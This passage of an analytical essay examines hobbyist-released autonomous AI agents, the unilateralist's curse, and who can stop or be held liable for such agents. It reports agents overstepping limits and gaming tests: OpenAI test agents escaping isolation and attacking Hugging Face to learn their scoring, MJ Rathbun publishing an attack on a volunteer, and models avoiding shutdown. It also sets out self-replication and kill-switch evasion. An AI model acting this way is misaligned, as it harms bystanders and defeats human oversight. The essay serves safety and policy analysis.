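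Neither measure does much for members of the public who are already dealing with an agent. Anyone can read the Automaton's code, but only an agent's creator has the right to audit that agent, and the creator may have told it to misbehave or stopped paying attention. Wen also defended agents that keep their trading strategies secret. Such secrecy is normal in business, but it conflicts with the idea that the community can watch how the agents evolve.

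Christopher reports a different defence from the software executive Nader Dabit. Dabit argued that experimentation has always been the spirit of crypto, and that most builders who moved it forward did so by releasing something weird before anyone understood why it mattered. This is a good reason not to dismiss an idea for being strange, but a weaker guide to who should bear the risk. If a new kind of token fails, the people who chose to buy it bear most of the losses, whereas an agent that funds itself by earning money on the open internet can harm people who never heard of the experiment.

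Christopher wanted more experiments like Wen's, but in controlled settings. He was uneasy about making survival an agent's goal when models had already gone to some lengths in tests to avoid being shut down. A simulated economy could show, without real victims, whether an agent that is running out of money starts to cheat, but not whether strangers would pay for its work, which is what Wen most wanted to prove.

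Wen and Buterin both expect AI to keep improving very quickly. Buterin wrote that "the exponential will happen regardless of what any of us do", and concluded that people should focus on choosing its direction instead of speeding it up. Wen treats the same expectation as a reason to start now. They disagree about whether one builder's choices still matter if the general trend is inevitable. Buterin's position seems stronger, since Wen's own safety argument assumes that it matters how people build these agents.

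### What the operators did

Builders' conduct is a useful check on what they say. For each main case, the table compares the operator's stated reasons with what they stood to gain and what they let other people see.

| Operator | Stated reason | Known or likely gain | What they made public | Named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT's operator | No reliable account | An audience | Two videos and the agent's tweets | No |
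| Andy Ayrey (Truth Terminal) | Exploring what models can do and, later, shaping future ones | Gifts of GOAT | The Infinite Backrooms conversations | Yes |
| Marvin Tong (Spore.fun) | Growing a "digital species" | Publicity and rent for Phala | The rules, with payments on a public ledger | Yes |
| MJ Rathbun's operator | A "social experiment" in fixing scientific software | None known | A statement and the soul document | No |
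| Sigil Wen (Automaton) | Letting AI act and pay for itself | Customers for Conway Cloud | The code, but not the agents' total income | Yes |
| Nik Pash (Lobstar Wilde) | Boredom | Publicity and a wallet worth six times what he put in | A detailed account of the accident | Yes |

All four named builders gained, or stood to gain, from being associated with their agents, so their public statements were partly promotion. Tong's and Wen's essays in particular read that way. The builders' other motives may still have been real. The two anonymous operators had less to promote, but their accounts are harder to check.

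Those two also ran the agents that threatened or attacked people, but the order of events doesn't suggest that they hid out of guilt. ChaosGPT's operator was anonymous from the first video. MJ Rathbun had separate accounts on an isolated machine before it had done any harm, and its operator said this protected their personal data. The operators may have foreseen trouble, or they may just have been careful in this one respect.

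Records of what the operator did are usually missing. Ayrey published thousands of conversations between models, but the drafts he rejected for Truth Terminal would be better evidence of how much of its character came from him. MJ Rathbun's operator quoted only a few of their own messages. Pash is an exception. He described his own part in his agent's accident, perhaps partly because he found the whole thing funny.

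This gap is a problem for people who say they want to learn what an agent does when left alone, because they would need a complete list of the times they intervened.

### Did any of them want to cause mass harm?

ChaosGPT's operator is the only one of these people who asked an agent to cause mass harm. They left two videos and a list of goals but no reliable explanation, so it is unknown whether they meant it.

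The list reads like a joke. It describes a cartoon villain that spreads chaos partly "for its own amusement", and the operator posted the results on YouTube, where they were bound to alarm people. The agent was also plainly unable to do what it was told. Someone who seriously wanted to destroy humanity would have had good reasons to keep quiet and wait for a better model. But people who commit violence sometimes announce it first, so the publicity doesn't prove that the operator was joking. The operator may also have been trying to frighten people about AI, which would have looked much the same.

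None of the other operators seems to have wanted anything like this. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted bugs fixed. Tong promised "a brutal AI arena" in which the brutality was directed at the agents. The first law of Wen's constitution forbids an agent from harming a human, even if the agent would otherwise die.

However, these cases are a poor guide to what everyone with an agent wants. They became known because someone advertised them or a victim blogged about them, and a person who wanted to hurt a lot of people would try to avoid both kinds of publicity.

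## How far would individual experimenters go?

Only ChaosGPT's operator asked for mass harm, and they may not have meant it. But people also cause harm by taking risks, and the risks these operators took are better documented than their intentions. The table lists the most reckless step in each main case and whatever still limited the agent or let its operator stop it.

| Agent | Most reckless step | Brake the operator kept |
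|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT (2023) | Gave it a destructive goal and turned off approvals | It ran on a computer the operator could switch off, with no money |
| Truth Terminal (2024) | Kept it posting while strangers bet money on what it wrote | The operator could review its posts and held its wallet |
| TEE_HEE (2024) | Gave up its passwords and wallet key | The passwords came back after seven days, and the developers could unplug the machine |
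| Spore.fun (2024) | Let agents with money produce more agents | A kill switch |
| MJ Rathbun (2026) | Left it running for six days after it attacked someone | An isolated machine that the operator could shut down |
| Automaton (2026) | Gave the public an agent that can spend, rewrite itself and copy itself | Built-in rules, a log of changes and control of the servers it rents |
| Lobstar Wilde (2026) | Gave it $50,000 and no spending limit | The operator could stop or restart it |

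Nobody is known to have released an agent with a destructive goal, its own funds and the ability to copy itself, which would be much more worrying than any of the agents above. ChaosGPT had the worst goal but no money, while Lobstar Wilde had plenty of money and instructions to have fun. The parts are all publicly available, so building such an agent mainly requires someone willing to combine them.

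Every operator could also still switch their agent off. Only some of these limits were deliberate, so they don't show that experimenters know where to stop. TEE_HEE's developers chose the seven-day limit, but ChaosGPT's operator may never have considered giving it money, because payments weren't among the features Auto-GPT advertised. Limits that exist only because the software can't do something will disappear as the software improves, even if nobody decides to remove them.

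Some safeguards, such as MJ Rathbun's isolated machine, also do little to protect strangers. Conway Research offers an automaton's creator a log of changes, which could help them work out what went wrong, but only afterwards and only if they read it.

### Did anyone check first?

People may have taken these steps because the agents were harmless, in which case they would presumably be more careful with dangerous ones. But they may never have checked whether the agents were harmless, and would then take the same steps with a stronger agent and find out later what it could do.

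The ChaosGPT case doesn't show how far individual experimenters would go, because it is unclear whether its operator thought the agent could do serious harm. Three weeks before ChaosGPT appeared, OpenAI had published tests in which GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. An operator who had read them could reasonably expect nothing worse than some unpleasant tweets, but the tweets would have been the same if the operator had never heard of the tests.

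MJ Rathbun is more informative because it did harm. Its operator learned that people were angry about the article, told the agent to act more professionally and left it running. Someone who was willing to run the agent only because it was harmless should have stopped it then, or at least made it ask before publishing anything else. This is the best evidence that some operators don't stop or restrict an agent after it does harm, but it comes from one person, who may have thought that an angry blog post was trivial or that the apology had settled the matter.

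The 2026 operators handed over more to their agents than ChaosGPT's did in 2023, although models had become far more capable. If people took risks only because agents were weak, the later operators would have been expected to hand over less. However, these were different people, and it had become much easier to give an agent money or leave it running. Better models also make fewer mistakes on ordinary work, so supervising them less can be sensible.

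Some builders have shown signs of caution. Nik Pash kept Lobstar Wilde away from strangers for weeks before he gave it money, and Andy Ayrey held back some of Truth Terminal's tweets. Other builders expected to fix problems after release. Sigil Wen's Automaton project warned users on its front page that "Some things may break (as expected early on)" and promised repairs. The warning was probably about ordinary bugs, and plenty of free software is released before its bugs are fixed. But the same page defines an automaton as an agent with "No human operator required", so there might be nobody around to notice what had broken.

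A dated record from before the release, showing what the operator had tested and what result would have made them cancel, would best distinguish the two explanations. None of these operators is known to have published one that covers harm to strangers.

Data on ordinary users would also help, because it wouldn't depend on a few well-known people's memories. Makers of agent programs could ask users to share their settings. If people take risks because agents are weak, fewer should turn off approvals when a more capable model comes out, or after a widely reported attack. If they don't check what an agent can do, the number should stay about the same or rise. A rise could also mean that people trust better models to make fewer mistakes, so an experiment would be easier to interpret. Researchers could give volunteers the same agent in a closed test environment, tell half of them that it had broken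 into outside systems during testing, and count how many in each group let it run unsupervised.

Nobody seems to have done this. Allen and colleagues include unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, but say research is needed to find out which threats are realistic.

The present evidence suggests that most of these operators did not check whether their agents were dangerous. They might act differently if someone showed them that an agent was dangerous. But a person who sincerely intends to be careful with dangerous agents can still release one because they assume it is harmless.

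### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, made this kind of mistake on November 2, 1988, when he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A university commission and the courts examined his case much more thoroughly than anyone has examined the AI cases. According to the federal appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), his goal was to demonstrate how poor network security was. He wanted the worm to spread widely but take up little of each computer's time, so that nobody would notice it.

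Morris limited the worm in two ways. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there, and it normally moved on if the computer reported one. The worm also stopped running whenever someone shut the computer down, which typically happened every week or two. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

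This was safe only if the worm rarely checked the same computer, and Morris greatly underestimated how often it would. An infected computer that was checked seven times between shutdowns would pick up one extra copy, which would hardly matter, but one that was checked 700 times would pick up 100. Each new copy also looked for other computers, so the checks became more frequent as the copies multiplied. Many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

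Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet’s first cyberattack* gives the usual estimate that the worm hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected to the internet. That estimate is rough. Morris's friend Paul Graham later recalled that someone had guessed 10%, and Clifford Stoll, who surveyed the network at the time, found about 2,000 infected machines. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reported thousands of infections by early the next morning. The appeals court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

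Morris did try to stop the worm. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent out anonymous instructions for killing it. But the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

Cornell's commission found that Morris had made only "minimal efforts" to stop the worm and had told nobody in a position of responsibility, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*. The commission thought he probably hadn't wanted to clog the computers, but clearly should have known that the worm would replicate uncontrollably. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) quotes its verdict that releasing the worm was "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences".

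The commission rejected the idea that Morris had released the worm to expose poor security. He declined an interview, so it had to speculate, but it suggested that he might just have been absorbed in his creation without thinking much about a purpose. Michael Rabin, a computer scientist whose work on randomness had inspired the one-in-seven rule, later said that Morris should have tried the worm on a simulator first.

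The comparison with AI agents has limits. Morris designed his worm to break into other people's computers, which none of the operators in the table asked an agent to do. The worm also followed fixed rules, so one badly chosen number could cause most of the damage. An AI agent might detect that it was clogging a network and stop, or it might get around its safeguards in a way its operator hadn't foreseen.

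Morris did not want his worm to cause damage, built in safeguards and tried to help within hours, but it still caused damage. The safeguards that today's operators kept are therefore reassuring only if someone has tested them.

### Agents that are no longer harmless

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published in August.

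Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway.

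This laboratory accident shows what an agent can do when its operator has asked for something much narrower, though it isn't evidence of what hobbyists would do. OpenAI's agents were told to pass a test and broke into another company's systems, while ChaosGPT, which was told to destroy humanity, only posted some tweets and ran a few searches.

An individual couldn't easily repeat it, though. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments, far more than most hobbyists could afford. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that most of the activity came from an internal model and only about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also concerned hacking, so the agents were already looking for security flaws. The investigators had so many long transcripts that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

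These limits affect when a private person could have a comparable agent more than whether they could have one at all. Some operators already leave agents running unchecked for a week. Anyone who does this with a much stronger agent is relying on an assumption about its abilities that was true in 2023.

### The unilateralist's curse

Most people who could release a dangerous agent would presumably choose not to, but that may not help much if one release is enough to do the damage.

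Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but Austin's release was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

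If several people are deciding whether to do something risky, the one who does it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. Auctions have a similar problem. As Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

In the paper's model, an act has a true value V*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. There are N people who could do it. They all want what is best for everyone, but nobody knows V*, so each makes an estimate with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning that F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, the chance p that one person acts by mistake, and the chance P that at least one of them does, are:

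p = 1 − F(−V*)

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V* is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person acts only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time, so one person alone will probably make the right decision. But the chance that all five people in a group refrain is 0.84^5, or 42%.

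| People who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

In this example, the group's behaviour depends on its most optimistic member, even though nobody is malicious and everyone's estimate is right on average.

People who release agents often have other motives, such as curiosity, attention or money, which make them more likely to act. Suppose each person enjoys the act enough to do it whenever their estimate is above −0.5 instead of zero. The chance that a given person acts then rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does rises from 58% to 84%.

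The Center for AI Safety applied the term to ChaosGPT more loosely, since it was worried about someone deliberately asking an AI to cause harm. The arithmetic is the same whatever the person's reason. If each of 1,000 people independently has a one in a thousand chance of releasing a dangerous agent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000).

The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how many people would do this. The chance that at least one person acts depends roughly on the number of people multiplied by each one's chance of acting. If each of 100,000 people had a one in 100,000 chance of acting, the result would also be 63%. OpenClaw was on hundreds of thousands of computers by February 2026. If 200,000 people could run a dangerous agent and each had a one in a million chance of doing so, there would be an 18% chance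 that at least one did.

### What a careful person would do

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. One way is to hold a vote. With five people and the numbers above, a majority would wrongly approve the act only about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one person would wrongly act if each decided alone.

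People can also correct for the problem without talking to each other, by asking what they would believe if they knew that everyone else had decided against acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of an act's value should be before they act, assuming that good and bad acts are equally likely. The estimate should be above 0.54 if two people could act, and above 1 if four could. If four people followed this rule when V* is −1, the chance that at least one of them would act would fall from about 50% to 9%.

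Both methods are hard to apply to AI agents. Potential operators don't know who the others are, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. A vote among them would also be skewed, since people who think releasing agents is a bad idea are less likely to have set one up. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that perhaps everyone the act affects should get a vote, which would have included Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer MJ Rathbun attacked.

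Scientists managed something similar in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they met at Asilomar the following February. But they were members of a profession who could find and persuade one another, and people don't need to belong to a profession to install OpenClaw.

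### Is the calculation too pessimistic?

The calculations assume that people decide independently, but people often read the same news, use the same software and copy each other. If everyone made exactly the same error, the chance that someone in a group of 20 would act would be 16%, the same as for one person. Reality is probably somewhere in between. If half the variance in people's errors comes from something they share, the chance for five people is about 41% instead of 58%, and for 20 people it is about 65% instead of 97%.

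Correlation weakens the curse considerably but doesn't remove it, and it makes releases come in clusters. Suppose the 1,000 people form 100 groups of ten who always do the same thing. The chance that anyone releases the agent falls from 63% to about 10%, but if one person releases it, at least nine others do too. People who release agents seem to follow fashions. Truth Terminal inspired a wave of imitators, and more than 18,000 automatons registered within days.

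The known cases are also a skewed sample. Many people have presumably run agents sensibly and attracted no attention, but some reckless people also go unnoticed because they keep quiet or their agents never do anything noteworthy. The famous cases therefore show that some people are willing to go that far, but not how many.

The release of Auto-GPT allows a very rough estimate of how many experimenters would give an agent a destructive goal. Within about two weeks, nearly 68,000 people had starred it on GitHub, and one person is known to have told it to destroy humanity, in a project called ChaosGPT. At the same rate, about three of 200,000 OpenClaw owners would do the same. The true number could be much higher, because many people who star a program never run it and others may have tried the same thing privately. The number with serious intent could be much lower, since ChaosGPT looks like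 a joke, though a capable agent given such a goal as a joke could still do real damage.

Perhaps the models would refuse. ChaosGPT's helper did, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions an OpenAI agent that judged the attack malicious and so wouldn't take part. Such refusals should stop many careless or half-serious operators, which makes them one of the better safeguards available.

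They are less effective against a determined person, who needs only one model that will comply. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, though for a different reason. People can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model. A model may also have no reason to refuse if the operator's request is innocent, as it was in both the MJ Rathbun case and OpenAI's test. One refusal didn't prevent the attack, because about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined it.

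Some people doubt that acting alone is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Important progress has often come from people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

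Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that acting alone could have helped in the past because pressures such as deference to authority made people too timid. That second reason hardly applies to AI agents, since very little discourages a hobbyist from starting one.

The objection is a good reason not to condemn every strange experiment. TEE_HEE, the sealed agent that posted for a week, posed little risk, and its makers learned something from it. The curse matters most when a single mistake could do great harm that nobody could undo, and no agent released so far is known to have posed that risk.

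Fear of punishment should also reduce the number of people willing to try. In the example with 1,000 people, halving each person's chance of trying would cut the chance of a release from 63% to 39%. To get it down to 5%, deterrence would have to make each person about 20 times less likely to try.

Deterrence is weakest for people who don't expect to do harm, because they see no reason to fear punishment. Deterrence also depends on identifying the people responsible. Morris released his worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, but investigators identified him and a jury convicted him. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The operators of ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun are still anonymous.

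## Who can stop a released agent, and who is liable for what it does?

Scott Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to shut the agent down, and the operator did. This worked only because the operator had come forward and was willing to cooperate. Otherwise Shambaugh would have needed help from one of the companies the agent relied on, or from a court.

### Six places to stop an agent

A released agent depends on several people and companies, and each can cut off something it needs.

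| Who | What they can cut off | What has happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The program | MJ Rathbun's operator shut it down, about six days after it attacked Shambaugh |
| Model provider | The model's replies | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its developer service in October 2026, which stopped any agent that could use only that model |
| Hosting company | The computer | The website build or die stops agents when their deposits run out |
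| Social platform | The account and its audience | One publishing site banned the OpenLife agent sami and another suspended it, but sami carried on elsewhere |
| Domain registrar | The web address | No known case involves a released agent |
| Exchange or token issuer | The money | Stablecoin issuers freeze tokens, but no known case involves a released agent |

The operator has the most control over an agent but may not be watching it. Even a large company running its own model can be slow to notice what its agents are doing. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' July attack on Hugging Face until days afterwards, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four groups against five AI companies.

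A model provider can stop an agent, and Lobstar Wilde's provider did so by accident when it rejected a faulty request. To stop one on purpose, the provider has to know which customer is responsible, but a victim usually sees only the agent's post, which may not identify the customer. A ban from one company might not stop an agent that, like MJ Rathbun, switches between several companies' models.

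A hosting company can turn off the computer an agent runs on without having to understand the agent. But an agent's posts don't show where it runs, so a victim may not know which company to contact. If the agent runs on its owner's machine, there is no hosting company to contact.

Platforms are easier to complain to, because the victim can see which site the agent is using. MJ Rathbun's code account and blog were both on GitHub, so GitHub could have removed the article and closed the account without knowing who the operator was. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts but make their owners responsible for what the accounts do. A ban doesn't stop the agent from running, and it may be able to post somewhere else.

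Domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, could do little about MJ Rathbun because its blog used an address belonging to GitHub. The best precedent for blocking web addresses is the response to Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. The worm checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions, so in 2009 a group of companies and internet organizations registered or blocked those addresses in advance. This largely cut the worm off from its authors, but the computers stayed infected.

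Exchanges and token issuers control some of an agent's money. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest stablecoins, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. They add that agents using the x402 payment standard pay overwhelmingly in stablecoins, so a company can freeze most of the money that moves this way. No company issues ether, so an exchange can only refuse to handle it. Freezing also has to be quick. The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about 15 minutes.

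### What open models and shared computers take away

How much open-weight models weaken the model provider's off switch depends on how good they are.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, took each open model's score on an index of AI progress and looked up when a closed model had first matched it. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

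Kimi was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Neither index measures how well a model would run a released agent. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

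Banning a customer from using a provider's newest model for something dangerous has a limited effect, because the customer may be able to download a model of similar general ability three or four months later.

However, they also need somewhere to run it. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 550 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most hobbyists would have to rent the hardware, and whoever rented it to them could turn it off. So for the largest models, open weights mostly shift the ability to shut an agent down from the model's maker to the host. Smaller open models can run at home, but they are less capable.

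Decentralized computing also makes hosts less able to stop an agent. Hu and colleagues describe networks that pay many people in tokens to lend out their processors, storage or bandwidth. The owner of one machine can unplug it, but can't remove an agent from the rest of the network. If the machine has a sealed processor, its owner also can't see what the agent is doing, so they have no particular reason to unplug the machine.

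An agent that used an open model on such a network would still depend on platforms to reach people, and on exchanges or token issuers for much of its money. These companies could isolate the agent but couldn't stop it from running.

### Unstoppable agents

Allen and colleagues take the possibility of "unstoppable autonomous agents" seriously but don't identify any that exist. Qu and colleagues expect fully self-sovereign agents in the near future but acknowledge that none exist now.

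The best evidence is about whether models can copy themselves. In research cited by Allen and colleagues, models made working copies of themselves on the machine they were running on. They could also do many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, such as renting a server or writing a program that spreads, but they failed to complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

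Those tests date from spring 2025, so they probably understate what models can do now. Allen and colleagues also cite an estimate that the length of tasks leading agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would have grown roughly sevenfold in the 20 months to December 2026. Agents that get better at long tasks don't necessarily get better at passing identity checks, but relying on a result that old would be unwise.

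Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone would detect and shut down an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene. The nearest precedent is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether. Most of the network switched to a version of the ledger that gave the money back, but some users refused, and Ethereum split in two. So the people who run a blockchain can overrule a program on it, but they are unlikely to do this for a harm as small as an insult.

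### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent could also become hard to stop because its owner has died or lost the key that controls it. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call such agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. (Botao Amber Hu also co-wrote the studies of Spore.fun and of agent builders.)

Most of the paper is a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. The authors tested the idea in a game, played with help from language models, in which one side designed rules and the other looked for ways around them.

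In the game, an official record of the owner's death lets the heir claim the agent. Attackers fake owners' deaths to steal their agents. Worse, the heir to a valuable agent has a reason to kill its owner. The designers add stricter checks, which bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. Finally, an agent invents a human heir, hires people to pass the identity checks, and inherits itself.

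Wallets, sealed processors and smart contracts that nobody can withdraw all exist, and a blockchain cannot detect that the holder of a wallet's key has died. But there is no death registry of the kind the standard requires, and no agent is known to have kept running uncontrolled after its owner died.

The paper also makes agents sound more durable than they are. Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain doesn't die but goes bankrupt, and that anyone can revive it by sending it money. This is a fair description of a smart contract, which the network's computers keep storing. An agent built on a language model also needs a server to run its loop. If the owner has wiped that server because nobody paid the rent, sending money to the agent's wallet won't restart the agent.

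Their main real example is Spore.fun, but its developers had a kill switch, and nearly all of its agents stopped running within months. For now, an abandoned agent seems much more likely to run out of money than to keep running outside anyone's control.

Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the fiction. If nobody can shut an agent down, they expect websites to delist it, stablecoin issuers to freeze its funds and other services to refuse to deal with it. They call this "quarantine rather than culling".

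### "The AI did it" in California

Stopping an agent doesn't compensate anyone it has already harmed. Victims usually have to sue for compensation, and the operator's obvious defence is that the agent acted alone.

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone can no longer argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". This rule, in California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has no exception for hobbyists. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, created it. The bill became law on October 13, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

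The law doesn't make operators automatically liable. The victim has to prove their case, and the operator can argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

Suppose an anonymous hobbyist's agent publishes a false article about a volunteer, and California law applies. The volunteer first has to identify the operator. In the United States, the volunteer can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to hand over account records. Courts generally want some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker. An operator who has paid a model provider or a host has probably left some trace, but following it takes time and money.

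The volunteer then has to show that the article contained at least one false statement of fact. Much of MJ Rathbun's article was speculation about Shambaugh's motives, which a court might treat as opinion. The invented details that Shambaugh complained of would be a better basis for a claim.

The person suing must also prove fault. A private person usually has to show at least that the defendant was careless, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An operator can still argue that they never read the article, because that concerns their own state of mind rather than the AI's autonomy. But MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog often and to stop asking how to reply to people, and its soul document included an instruction not to back down. A plaintiff could easily argue that this was careless, and leaving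 the article online after learning about it would be even harder to excuse.

Over time, operators will also find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In February 2026, an operator could plausibly say that they had never heard of an agent attacking a stranger, but that excuse is weaker for anyone who releases a similar agent after the publicity about MJ Rathbun.

The volunteer might therefore have a reasonable claim against an operator they could identify. The claim might not be worth pursuing, though, because a lawsuit can easily cost more than a hobbyist can pay.

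### Hobbyists under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "deployers", the people and organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. Its definition leaves out anyone using the system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". An unpaid hobbyist who runs an agent therefore seems to have no duties as a deployer, while someone who runs one as a business does. The definition is less clear for a project like Truth Terminal, which began as a hobby and came to hold millions of dollars' worth of tokens.

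The exclusion has a limited effect on victims of defamation. Most of the duties it removes concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and running a coding agent with a blog isn't a high-risk use. People who break the Act can be fined, but the Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. The volunteer in the example would have to rely on national defamation law, which doesn't exempt hobbyists.

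EU data protection law may be more useful. It also exempts purely personal activities, but in 2003 the EU's highest court ruled that this exemption didn't cover publishing personal information on the internet for anyone to read. The case concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden who had written about her colleagues on a web page. By the same reasoning, an operator whose agent researches a stranger and posts the results might be responsible for how the agent used that person's data.

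Both routes have the same weakness as a Californian lawsuit, which is that somebody has to find the operator.

### Courts and lawmakers in 2026

No court is known to have ruled on whether a hobbyist is liable for what a released agent does. The AI cases of 2026 have mostly involved companies, which are easy to find and able to pay.

In June, a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. The court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers for themselves and treated the summaries as the company's own expression (Schneier, 2026). In *AI and Liability*, security expert Bruce Schneier places the ruling in an old dispute about who counts as a carrier and who as a publisher. A phone company isn't liable for what its customers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it chooses to print. The operator of a blogging agent looks more like the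 newspaper, since they set up the blog and chose what would write it.

In July, a court refused Google's request to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision doesn't establish that Google is liable.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and want court orders instead of damages. Their complaint is about actions as well as words. They allege, among other things, that AI agents tried to hack a university library and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

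Criminal law may leave a bigger gap. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted without instructions. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

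A comparison with Robert Morris shows why. He argued that he hadn't meant his worm to do any damage, but the appeals court ruled that prosecutors only had to prove that he meant to get into the computers without permission, which he plainly did. An operator who asks an agent to fix bugs and later learns that it has broken into a server may not have intended even the break-in.

Allen and colleagues find a similar uncertainty in financial regulation. They discuss the prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. The US argument depended on the defendants having run the service, not just written its code. If an agent sets up and runs a service by itself, it is unclear who the operator is. A rule based on continuing effort could also, perversely, make someone who abandoned an agent completely harder to hold responsible than someone who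 monitored it. AB 316 avoids this problem in civil cases because it also covers people who only developed or modified the AI.

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. In October, its AI task force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to repair any harm, Stanciuc writes. Members of Congress want to change the law, but the proposals she describes target developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

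Some senators want to impose civil and criminal liability on both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Depending on the wording, that liability could extend to hobbyists.

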